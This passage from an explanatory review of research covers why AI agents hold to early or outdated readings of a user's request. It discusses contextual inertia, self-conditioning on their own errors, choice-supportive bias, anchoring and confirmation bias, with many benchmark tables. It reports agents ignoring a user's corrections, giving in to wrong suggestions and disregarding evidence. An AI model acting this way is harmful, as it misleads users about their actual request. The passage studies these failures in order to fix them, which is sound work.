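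But this test was easier than the one in 2025, because the first message gave the task and at least one detail, and the user held back less. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the original maths conversations, its score fell from 94.5 to 69.6. A newer model may therefore cope with a couple of late details but still do badly when a request arrives in fragments.

Tack and colleagues also came closer than the other studies to measuring the model's reading directly. After each turn of the maths conversations, they asked GPT-5.1 to state what the user currently wanted, and a second model checked the answer. GPT-5.1's answers were right 98% to 99% of the time after late details, 96% to 98% after changed details, and 82% to 89% after switches of task. So on simple maths problems, it almost always updated its stated reading when details arrived late or changed. It gave no probabilities, so the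 results don't show how firmly it had held its earlier reading.

Some of the failures on agent tasks had another cause, the limit of 100 tool calls per turn. GPT-5.1 went from fixing 72% of software problems to fixing none when the conversation included all six changes. It tended to use up its calls, and the agents in this test spent most of theirs looking through the code.

In *ToolTurns* (2026), users made follow-up requests instead of withholding details. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. Part of that drop may come from the grading, because the judge didn't have the tool results from earlier requests. None of these experiments included the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

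### Users who change their minds

When a user changes their mind instead of just adding a late detail, the agent has to discard part of the earlier request. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a test of this called IntentFlux. A simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements, then asks for the final answer without restating the request. The finance manager might ask for calendar quarters, switch to fiscal quarters, ask the agent to leave out refunds, and then withdraw the instruction about refunds. Zhang and colleagues kept a withdrawn requirement in the test only if obeying it would change the grade.

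They first ran Gemini 3.5 Flash on 627 tasks at three levels of difficulty, with scores from 0 to 1:

| | Replaced values per task | Withdrawn requirements per task | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.476 |
| Medium | 1.71 | 1.67 | 0.419 |
| Hard | 2.24 | 2.50 | 0.384 |

The effect varied a lot by task. Scores on the LiveCodeBench programming problems fell from 0.58 to 0.27 between the easy and hard levels, while scores on tool calls rose slightly, from 0.66 to 0.71.

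The hard conversations were also longer, averaging 37 turns against 13 for the easy ones. To test whether length caused the lower scores, Zhang and colleagues put the final request in the first message and had the user confirm in each later turn that nothing had changed. The average score was 0.734, close to the 0.778 for a single message and far above the 0.469 for matching conversations with changes, so length alone can't explain the loss. But this control also supplied every detail at the start, so it doesn't show how much of the harm came from withdrawn information and how much from late information.

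Zhang and colleagues then compared eight models on 125 tasks. The table gives the share of tasks that each model got completely right:

| Model | Single message | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.240 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.376 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.320 | 0.264 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.576 | 0.368 | 0.304 | 0.232 |
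| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.264 | 0.224 |
| HY3 | 0.592 | 0.328 | 0.304 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.312 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.592 | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.232 |

The single-message scores are better than they look because 42 of the 125 tasks are captions and summaries, which rarely earn full marks. A model that solved only the other 83 tasks would score about 0.66. On the hard conversations, every model lost more than half of its single-message score.

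The effect was smaller when Qwen3.5-122B used tools for simulated tasks such as arranging deliveries. Its partial-credit score was 0.10 lower when it had to work out the final request from the conversation, but it completed just as many tasks in full.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, StateForge, has a model keep a running list of the requirements that still apply. When the user replaces or withdraws one, StateForge removes it from the list, along with any conclusions that depended on it. The current list then goes into the context just before the user's latest message. With Qwen3.5-122B at the medium level, the average scores were:

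| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conversation alone | 0.367 |
| Conversation with one of two history-shortening tools | 0.354 and 0.392 |
| Conversation with StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| Conversation with the true final request | 0.549 |
| Single message | 0.778 |

StateForge recovered about a quarter of the loss. Its detailed bookkeeping may not be the reason, because two simpler recaps with the same computing budget did not do measurably worse.

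Even giving the agent the true final request recovered less than half of the loss. As in Laban and colleagues' recap test, the old conversation was still in the context, and a correct statement of the request wasn't enough to overcome it. That conversation held both the user's outdated messages and the agent's replies, so the result doesn't show which caused the loss.

Agents can also fail after they stop following outdated instructions. When Zhang and colleagues examined individual runs, they found that agents often dropped a requirement the user had withdrawn. When the user replaced a requirement, a common mistake in tool calls was to put the new value in the wrong field. An agent that does this has noticed the change but carried it out badly.

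## Does a model's own earlier output hold it to its first reading?

By step 30, the agent working on the revenue report can see one sentence from the manager and dozens of its own queries and tables, all organized by calendar quarter. Those tables might keep it using calendar quarters when a fresh agent with the same request and files would hesitate. The experiments on changing requests couldn't separate the effect of the model's replies from that of the user's outdated messages. To measure the effect of a model's own output, researchers have to change that output and leave everything else the same.

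### Showing a model its own answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested this with a single short answer. They gave Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, each with two options, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The model answered, then got a chance to answer again. In half of the trials its context included its first answer ("My answer is b"), and in the other half "xx" replaced the letter. This test wouldn't work on people, because they remember an answer they have just given. A language model has only its context to work from, so hiding the letter gives it a fresh second attempt.

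The second message also included advice from a fictional adviser, described as another model with an accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers made up the adviser's answers, which agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or were blanked out. They calculated the tested model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the letters a and b, adjusted to match its accuracy on a separate set of questions. The model never stated this confidence, which was in a factual answer rather than in its reading of a request.

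The model changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. The trials with a blank adviser give the clearest comparison, because the second message contained no new information. In those trials, the model's average confidence in its first answer hardly moved when that answer was hidden. When the answer was visible, confidence rose by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model never changed its answer.

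The model had produced that answer moments earlier from the same knowledge, so seeing it gave the model no reason to be more confident. By the martingale standard, its average confidence should have stayed the same. Kumaran and colleagues call the effect choice-supportive bias, a term from research on human decisions.

### Imitation or belief?

A model's earlier output could hold it to a reading in two ways. The model may imitate the output, because language models tend to continue patterns in their context, so after thirty tables headed "January to March" it is likely to write another. Or it may treat the output as evidence that the reading is right. If asked what the manager meant, an agent that was only imitating might still say that fiscal quarters were quite possible, but an agent that had become more certain of its reading would be less likely to say so.

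These are hard to separate in the latitude experiment because it measures confidence as the probability of a piece of text. With "My answer is b" already in the context, the letter b could become more likely through repetition alone. Kumaran and colleagues ran three further experiments to find out what caused the effect.

One study tested whether a model simply copies its earlier answer. The model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. It changed the planted answer in 74.5% of those cases, compared with 8.8% when it saw its own correct answer, so it was still reading the question and not just copying. But the model made no mistakes on this task. It could copy more when it is unsure, as it would be with an ambiguous request.

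Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the bias arises simply because models give more weight to text in the context than to facts they learned in training. They invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts were in the context too. The model still changed its answer less often when it could see that answer (17.2% of cases) than when it couldn't (33.2%).

When the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from another model of similar size, the bias disappeared. The model changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This is the best evidence that the bias is more than imitation, because a model that was only imitating the visible answer should do so whichever model gave it. One would expect the opposite from a rational thinker, since another model's answer is a second opinion and could justify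 some extra confidence, whereas the model's own answer only repeats what it already knew.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model is driven to stay consistent with itself, and that it may use its own choice as a substitute for the evidence that led to that choice. This second explanation resembles the mistake Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model learns from its own guess as if an informed expert had made it.

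An earlier answer can also affect a model's answer to a different question, where there is nothing to copy. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, inserted a Yes or No into a model's earlier turn and measured the effect on its next answer. For example, the model might appear to have said that chess is a sport and then be asked whether chess is mainly a hobby. Switching the inserted word changed the probability of a later Yes by 6 to 22 percentage points on average in 21 of 22 open models, and by 71 points in the remaining one, a very small model. Cancelling a single direction in each model's hidden states removed at least 83% of the effect, though in a few models this also changed many answers to questions asked on their own.

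However, the direction of the effect could change with the prompt. One version of Qwen3-4B became more likely to say Yes after an earlier Yes for 81% of question pairs when the prompt described it as a helpful assistant, but for only 12% when the prompt told it to answer as a member of the public in a survey. So an earlier answer can influence a later judgment without making the model more consistent. Armstrong also inserted the first answers instead of letting the models choose them, and did not measure whether the models became surer of them.

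### Contrary advice

Gemma was also too quick to give way. When it couldn't see its first answer, contrary advice lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule justified, while supporting advice raised it by about the right amount. Suppose the model is 80% sure and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Its confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

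and it should keep its answer. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to 0.37, and it would switch. Even worthless advice could have this effect. When the prompt described the adviser as 50% accurate, which is no better than chance, the model still switched more than half the time if its initial confidence was below about 0.77.

Kumaran and colleagues found both biases in other models, although they couldn't measure confidence in OpenAI's o1-preview:

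| Model | Changed its answer after contrary advice, answer hidden | Answer visible | Fall in confidence relative to Bayes' rule, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | Not measured |

GPT-4o differed from the other models. With a blank adviser, it changed a visible answer only 0.7% of the time, compared with 35.2% when the answer was hidden. But it nearly always changed a visible answer when the adviser disagreed. For GPT-4o, at least, seeing its own answer made it more likely to keep that answer only when nothing contradicted it. An agent sees nothing that contradicts its reading of the task as long as its queries run without error.

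These models are all from 2025 or earlier, and each trial involved one short answer. The study therefore can't show whether current models have the same bias, or whether thirty tables raise confidence more than one does.

### Inertia in conversations

In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of whole replies. They use "contextual inertia" to mean that a model keeps to its earlier reasoning even after new instructions have made parts of it invalid. In their example, a model recommends ride-hailing to a traveler in a hurry. When the traveler changes the budget, the model sticks with its plan and suggests finding a carpool, which takes time the traveler doesn't have.

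The researchers used two kinds of conversation. In one, the user gave details gradually, as in Laban and colleagues' experiment. In the other, the first message was complete but contained wrong values, which the user then corrected one at a time. The second kind is closer to what happens when a manager sees a table organized by calendar quarter and explains that the fiscal year starts in February.

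GPT-4o then judged how closely each final answer followed the reasoning in the reply before it. Most followed it closely, and wrong answers did so about as often as right ones, so the models kept bad reasoning as readily as good reasoning. Following an earlier reply can still be reasonable, since correcting one number in a maths problem may leave every other step the same.

GPT-4o also sorted the failures by cause, and traced 70% to 90% of them to earlier replies that were wrong or had become misleading as new information arrived. The rest were new mistakes in the final answer. Chen and colleagues included only problems that the model usually solved when it got everything in one message, so the failures were not simply due to a lack of ability. But while a transcript can show that an error recurred, it can't show whether the model would have made the same error without the earlier reply.

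Their remedy is a form of reinforcement learning. The model practises on conversations where it does worse than it would with the complete request in one message. It earns a reward for a correct final answer, plus a smaller reward for an answer that it would have been likely to write without the conversation:

$$R_s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} P_0\left(m_t \mid \text{complete request},\, m_{<t}\right)\right)^{1/T}$$

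Here P₀ is the probability that the model, before this training, assigns to each answer token m_t, given the complete request and the answer's earlier tokens. R_s is the geometric mean of these probabilities over all T tokens. For a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, R_s is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. An answer that makes sense only as a continuation of the old conversation gets a low R_s.

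The table gives average accuracy over the two kinds of maths conversation and one kind of programming conversation:

| Model | Before training | Rewarded for correct answers only | With the extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.439 | 0.520 | 0.572 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.540 | 0.659 | 0.676 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.652 | 0.731 | 0.784 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.398 | 0.473 | 0.498 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced 60% to 88% of the improvement, so the extra reward helped but wasn't the main cause. Qwen3-4B also improved on programming, from 0.370 to 0.552, though the training used only maths problems. After training, the models still followed good earlier replies closely but followed bad ones less, which is better than ignoring the conversation.

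The extra reward has a weakness when requests are underspecified, because it uses the model's own answer to the complete request as the target. If the model would assume calendar quarters even after seeing the whole request, the training encourages it to keep making that assumption. Chen and colleagues also assume that the user eventually supplies every detail without being asked.

This work measured only behavior and didn't ask the models how sure they were. A final answer that repeats an old assumption might come from imitation or from real confidence in it.

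### Errors that lead to more errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found that models make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier mistakes. They call this self-conditioning. In their very simple task, the model got a list of words, each with a number, then one word per turn, and had to keep a running total of the numbers.

A turn counted as correct if the model updated its last total correctly, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the model had written 35 when the total should have been 40, and the next number was 10, then 45 counted as correct.

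To isolate the effect of mistakes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then tested the model at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models were almost perfectly accurate, so the length of the context hardly affected them. But accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, even for very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.

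Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because training teaches language models to produce a likely continuation of a text, and a record full of errors is likely to continue with more errors. On this account, the models made new mistakes by imitating the record, which is different from defending an old mistake. Self-conditioning could therefore explain why an agent's work becomes less accurate, but not why the agent would grow surer that the manager meant calendar quarters.

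Reasoning seemed to solve the problem for Qwen3 models trained through reinforcement learning to think before answering. They were unaffected even when every earlier answer in the context was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Prompting an ordinary model to work step by step didn't have the same effect. The difference may come from the training, or from the Qwen3 models' context no longer including their reasoning from earlier turns.

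This is encouraging, because many current agents use models of this kind. But although a model can recalculate a total from numbers still in its context, it can't work out what the manager meant if the request doesn't make that clear. o1-preview also showed choice-supportive bias despite its reasoning, changing its latitude answers 18.1% of the time when they were visible and 42.6% when they were hidden. o1-preview was an early reasoning model, so newer ones may behave differently.

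Sinha and colleagues tried two other remedies. The first was telling the model to check its previous total each turn. This helped the Gemma models at first, but the checks used up their context and accuracy then fell sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made mistakes in the check itself. The second remedy, showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns, worked better, and the model went longer without a mistake as the history got shorter. Earlier turns could be dropped because the model needed only the latest total to continue.

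Sinha and colleagues found signs of the same pattern in more realistic tasks. They read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They judged about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of research questions for assistants, to be similar to self-conditioning, along with 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on the household tasks in ALFWorld. These figures come from reading the notes, so they don't establish what caused the failures.

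### Agents that imitate their own actions

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, looked for imitation in the model's attention, the weight it gives to each earlier piece of text as it writes. When writing the fifth token of a reply, for example, the model gave a lot of weight to tokens around the fifth position in its previous replies. As the history grew, it paid more attention to its own replies, while its attention to the user's messages stayed about the same. They call the resulting tendency to repeat itself conversational inertia. They do not claim to have proved that this attention pattern causes worse performance.

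A maze experiment shows more directly that an agent's earlier actions affect its later ones. The agent always started from the same square, with the same best route ahead, but the researchers gave it one of two made-up histories. In one, it had taken an efficient route (left, left, up, up). In the other, it had gone back and forth (right, left, right, left). The agent did much worse after the back-and-forth history.

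Dropping the oldest moves did not solve this. In one setup, the agent could see only its last six rounds, so the made-up moves soon disappeared. It still scored just 3.1 after the bad history, because by then it had copied the pattern into its own newer moves, which were still visible. Another setup deleted all but the latest round each time the history reached twelve rounds, which raised the score to 32.8. For the revenue report, deleting the original calendar-quarter query would likewise do little good if the next twenty tables still used calendar quarters.

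Wan and colleagues compared ways of shortening the history on eight kinds of task, including mazes, shopping and word games. These are the average scores:

| Model | Full history | Last six rounds | Regular clearing | Regular clearing with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

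All three models did worst with their full history. Adding summaries of the deleted rounds did not improve performance overall, which suggests that summaries may help agents mainly by removing the old text.

The researchers also trained models to resist inertia. At the same point in a run, they had a model choose one action after seeing a long history and another after seeing only the last six rounds. They then trained it to prefer the action based on the shorter history. This method doesn't require correct answers or a judgment about which action was better. Combined with regular clearing, it raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 68.9 to 72.5, but Llama-3.1-8B gained only 0.6 points.

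The maze result is good evidence of imitation, since an agent has no obvious reason to think walking back and forth is a good plan. It does not show whether the agent became more confident. The models tested were also small and without reasoning, and are probably more prone to this kind of loop than the best current agents.

### Taking the replies out

Researchers have disputed why models fail when details arrive gradually. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) was the first study to remove the model's earlier guesses without also making the request clearer. It used the maths problems from Laban and colleagues' experiment, left the user's messages unchanged and replaced each of the model's replies with a placeholder.

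Accuracy partly recovered. In some of the conversations that recovered, the model had earlier invented a detail or wrongly concluded that the problem was impossible, then carried the mistake forward. This supports Laban and colleagues' view that models rely too heavily on their own earlier answers. But since accuracy didn't recover fully, the scattered form of the request probably lowers it too.

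Huang and colleagues also shortened real conversations between people and chatbots, on subjects such as programming, science and creative writing. They had four models, including GPT-5.2, continue the conversations with different amounts of history, and GPT-5 judged the results:

| What the model could see besides the current message | Quality compared with the full history |
|---|---|
| The user's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | Often better |
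| The latest exchange only | Often about the same |
| The user's messages only | Slightly worse |
| Nothing | Much worse |

Short histories worked well partly because people often change the subject, and about 36% of later messages made sense on their own. Full histories also led models to repeat what they had already written. Their answers were about 25% shorter when they were given summaries instead.

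In the main comparison, though, the old replies came from the original chatbots, not the models being tested. When Huang and colleagues used each model's own replies, removing them often made no difference to quality.

They also looked for cases where an earlier reply had damaged a later one, which they call context pollution. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as judge, found it in 14.3% of GPT-5.2's replies and at least once in 39.3% of conversations. In the most common type, which is also the closest to a misread request, the model followed an assumption or task from an earlier reply despite the user's latest instruction. In another type, the model carried over old code where it no longer belonged. For example, one user asked for a program that grouped data by one method and later asked for a different method, but the model kept a setting from the old program, which caused a bug.

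To check whether long histories caused the problems, Huang and colleagues replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated the answers again. All 96 problems they retested disappeared. This makes length an unlikely cause, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the problems were almost certain to disappear once the model had no old code to carry over. Some might also have disappeared if the model had tried again with the original history, but the researchers didn't test this.

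In one of the new answers, GPT-5.2 apologized for the unrelated text, writing that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies". It had written none of that text, but it took responsibility because the text appeared where its own replies should have been. In the latitude experiment, choice-supportive bias disappeared when an answer seemed to the model to come from elsewhere. An agent might therefore judge its own tables more fairly if the software presented them as another agent's work, though none of these researchers tested this on a long task.

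### What a fresh context loses

Clearing the context is most useful when the agent can continue from the current state alone, as with a running total or a maze, and less useful when the next step depends on something the agent learned earlier. An agent looking for a mug, for example, needs to remember which cupboards it has already opened. In tests by Wan and colleagues, regular clearing helped on average, but GPT-4o-mini did better with its full history on household tasks (62.0 against 54.5) and shopping (45.5 against 39.8).

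The same problem comes up in conversation. Huang and colleagues describe a user who asked for a list of references and then wrote, "The second one is not working." That message makes no sense without the list. They trained a small program to decide when a model needed its earlier replies. With this program, the model kept over 99% of its performance with the full history, but used only 13% fewer tokens.

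Summaries can preserve important facts, but they can also carry an early mistake into the new context. Wan and colleagues tried this on 128 of BrowseComp's web research questions, running each one twice:

| What the agent kept after clearing | Gave an answer before running out of steps | Accuracy of those answers | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29% | 56% | 25.0 |
| Summaries only | 64% | 37% | 27.7 |
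| Last six rounds | 31% | 61% | 29.3 |
| Last six rounds and summaries | 31% | 63% | 28.1 |

Agents with only summaries were much more likely to answer, but their answers were less likely to be right. Wan and colleagues suspect that errors in the summaries misled them, and that including a few rounds of the original record limited this effect. But the overall score did not fall, so some of the extra wrong answers may have been on difficult questions where an agent would otherwise have run out of steps. The overall scores are too close to show which method is best.

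For the revenue report, a good summary would keep the manager's exact words, anything relevant from the company's files, and a note that the agent assumed calendar quarters. It could leave out the thirty tables, which the agent can reopen.

A fresh context can help show how much of an agent's confidence came from doing the work, but it can't correct a preference the model had from the start. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related technique called self-blinding, in which a fresh copy of the model evaluates a decision before seeing any context that might bias it.

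## Do first impressions and past effort bias an agent's later search?

The first file an agent opens, its initial guess and the work it has already done could all affect where it looks next. If they steer the agent towards evidence for its early reading, it may grow surer of that reading without testing it. Psychologists have studied these influences on people for decades as anchoring, confirmation bias and sunk cost.

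Anchoring is giving too much weight to the first information or hypothesis encountered. If the revenue agent first opens a chart labelled "January to March", it might stay with calendar quarters even after reading a memo about the fiscal year. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and to discount evidence against it. The agent might search the shared drive for "January to March revenue" and never open the company handbook. Confirmation bias overlaps with belief entrenchment, but it also affects which evidence the agent collects. The sunk cost fallacy is continuing with something because of the effort already put into it. After making thirty tables by calendar quarter, the agent might finish the report that way even if it now suspects that the manager meant fiscal quarters.

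Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, looked for all three biases in ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Their questions were about invented people and events, and each came with 19 to 29 very short documents that the agent could search by keyword and open one at a time. Within each main comparison, only the agent's starting point changed. The researchers measured only behaviour. They knew which answer each document supported, so they could follow an agent from its queries to the documents it opened and then to its answer. Because the questions were clear, the agents' mistakes were about facts and not about what the user wanted.

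### The order of the first results

One question was who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents named Ines Ashdown, the correct answer, and two named Maren Morrow. The first page of results always showed one document for each name and one unrelated document. To test for anchoring, Xiao and Yu swapped the order of the two names.

Agents gave the wrong name more often when it came first. The increase was clear in nine of the ten models, ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM-5 to 66 for MiniMax M2.5. It was 26 points for Claude Opus 5. GLM-5's figure is low partly because it declined to choose a name in 89% of its runs. Claude Fable 5 left too many answers blank to determine the direction of the effect.

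When Xiao and Yu instead put all five relevant documents in the prompt, the order of the documents had no detectable effect on nine of the models. This suggests that first impressions matter more when an agent has to search. But the searching agents had only three tool calls, so one that searched once and opened one document for each name had one source on each side and no obvious way to choose. Models given all five documents saw three sources against two. The order of the search results may therefore have mostly broken ties, which is less worrying than outweighing better evidence.

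The models also went wrong at different stages. When the wrong name came first, Opus 5 opened the correct document in only 58 of 200 runs. It never gave the wrong name in those runs, but it did in 43% of the other 142. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the correct document in 193 runs and still gave the wrong name in 69% of them. More reading might help Opus 5 but would probably do little for Sol.

Relying on the first information an agent finds is sometimes reasonable. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, showed the open model gpt-oss-120B a number and then asked it to estimate a quantity. The number had no effect when the model knew the answer, but when the quantity was invented, the model's estimate was typically close to the number. Bose points out that this may be reasonable, because the number was the only information available. The revenue agent's first chart is also evidence about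 what the company uses. The chart becomes an anchor if the agent still relies on it just as heavily after finding the company handbook.

### One false article at the top

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested what happens when an agent's first search result is wrong and persuasive. They generated thousands of articles about invented laws, companies and events, then placed one false article at the top of the agent's first search results. The agent could keep searching for up to 100 rounds.

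| Model | Accuracy without the false article | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

In one example, the agents had to find the maximum fine under an invented law. At least four articles gave the correct figure of $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million and described the correct figure as a common mistake. GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still gave the wrong figure.

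The agents made little extra effort to resolve the conflict. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls without the false article and 6.61 with it. The agents' stated confidence stayed high while their accuracy fell sharply. People using the same search tool answered 98% of a 50-question sample correctly without the false article and 93% with it, so the questions were answerable.

Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents anchor on the top result, but their experiment can't separate the effect of the article's position from that of its content. They never placed the same article lower in the results, and an article that argues against the truth could mislead an agent from any position. All the models they tested are also well over a year old. Xiao and Yu's swap is better evidence that order matters, and they found the effect in newer models.

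### A wrong suggestion

To test for confirmation bias, Xiao and Yu asked an agent questions such as who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three documents supported the correct author and three supported someone else. In some runs, the user suggested the wrong author, said they weren't sure, and asked the agent to check. The table compares these runs with runs without a suggestion. Counter-evidence means a document that supports the correct author.

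| Model | Fall in accuracy (points) | Fall in runs where counter-evidence appeared in the results | Fall in runs where the agent opened it | Gave the suggested answer after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25% |
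| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0% |

The two GPT models went wrong in their queries. The share of Luna's queries that contained the suggested name rose from 14% to 79%, and a keyword search for that name mostly returned documents that supported it. Searching for a name the user asked about is a sensible first step, but the models made the mistake of stopping there when they had calls left. When Sol did open counter-evidence, it never gave the suggested answer.

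When given a suggested answer, Qwen3-Next usually had counter-evidence in its results but opened it in only a quarter of its runs, compared with 58% without a suggestion. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku opened it in most runs and sometimes gave the suggested answer anyway. The suggestion explains only part of MiniMax's errors, because MiniMax gave the same wrong answer in 23% of comparable runs without one. The suggestion did no detectable harm to the newer Claude Sonnet models or Opus 5.

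The agents may have trusted the user. In other runs, Xiao and Yu asked the agent to state its own hypothesis before searching. These runs are closer to the revenue report, because an early reading usually comes from the agent itself. Accuracy clearly changed only for GLM-5 in those runs, and it improved. But the agents knew nothing about these invented people and had little reason to favour any name. The revenue agent has a plausible reason to expect calendar quarters, so it might hold to that guess more firmly.

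### Looking for evidence against a guess

Xiao and Yu also told six of the models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis before answering. The changes below are in percentage points, relative to runs with the same wrong suggestion but no such instruction.

| Model | Runs where the agent opened counter-evidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 |
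| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 |

GLM-5 was already opening the counter-evidence, so the instruction seems to have changed how it used what it read. MiniMax read more of the counter-evidence and did worse. Telling agents to open a source for each candidate answer helped less.

In a 1960 test of confirmation bias, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 will be told that the set fits, and may grow surer of a wrong guess. Trying 1, 2, 10 would expose the mistake, because that set fits the rule but not the guess.

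Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave similar puzzles to eleven setups of various models, some with reasoning turned on. The models mostly chose tests that fitted their current guess. Qwen3-32B with reasoning, for example, made only 0.14 tests that contradicted its guess for every one that fitted it. Prompts that encouraged the models to try opposite examples, or had them track two complementary rules, raised the average success rate of the six reasoning setups from 42% to 56%. But reasoning helped Qwen3-32B even though it made the model less likely to test against its guess, so success didn't depend only on the choice of tests.

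The revenue agent's calendar queries are a weak test, like trying 8, 10, 12, because they would run whichever reading was correct. Comparing its first-quarter total with the figure in the last annual report would be a better test.

### Reading the evidence and keeping the answer

The same failure appears in agents that do scientific work. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), which covers more than 25,000 runs in eight fields, reports that agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a belief after it was refuted in only 26%. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed the data behind a question's original answer. Claude agents noticed the loss, but their answers still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. Some of those answers may have come from knowledge the models already had, which would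 mean the agents weren't using the data even when it was available.

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, measured how often models keep a first answer after new facts have made it wrong. Their test is a conversation without tools, about things with made-up names. A model might learn that kitylus usually float and that Deraw is a kitylu, and conclude that Deraw floats. It should withdraw that conclusion if it later learns that Deraw is an exception. The anchoring rate covers only cases where the correct answer changed between the first turn and the last:

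$$\text{anchoring rate} = \frac{\text{cases where the model ended on its first answer and was wrong}}{\text{cases where the correct answer changed}}$$

Default reasoning uses general rules with exceptions, as in the example. Inheritance reasoning uses properties that pass down from a category to its members.

| Model | Default reasoning | Inheritance reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 0.483 | 0.220 |
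| GPT-5.1 | 0.433 | 0.051 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.396 | 0.635 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.020 | 0.003 |

The rates vary too much to say that language models in general anchor. Turning on reasoning nearly removed the problem in Qwen3-32B, and reasoning similarly protected Qwen3 models from their own earlier errors in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. Each model could also see its previous answers, so the rate may reflect choice-supportive bias as well as the influence of the first facts.

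A model can rarely end on an outdated answer and still revise poorly at some steps, as GPT-5-mini did. When a new fact in a default-reasoning problem should have overturned its "yes", it gave the correct answer 20% of the time, even though it correctly labelled 95% of those facts as weakening the conclusion. GPT-5.1 gave the correct answer in 3.5% of such cases. These labels don't prove that the models understood the facts before answering. When Sadhu and colleagues asked six other models to label the facts before answering, five labelled fewer of them correctly, and all six still tended to keep a "yes" they should have dropped.

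### Ten steps down a dead end

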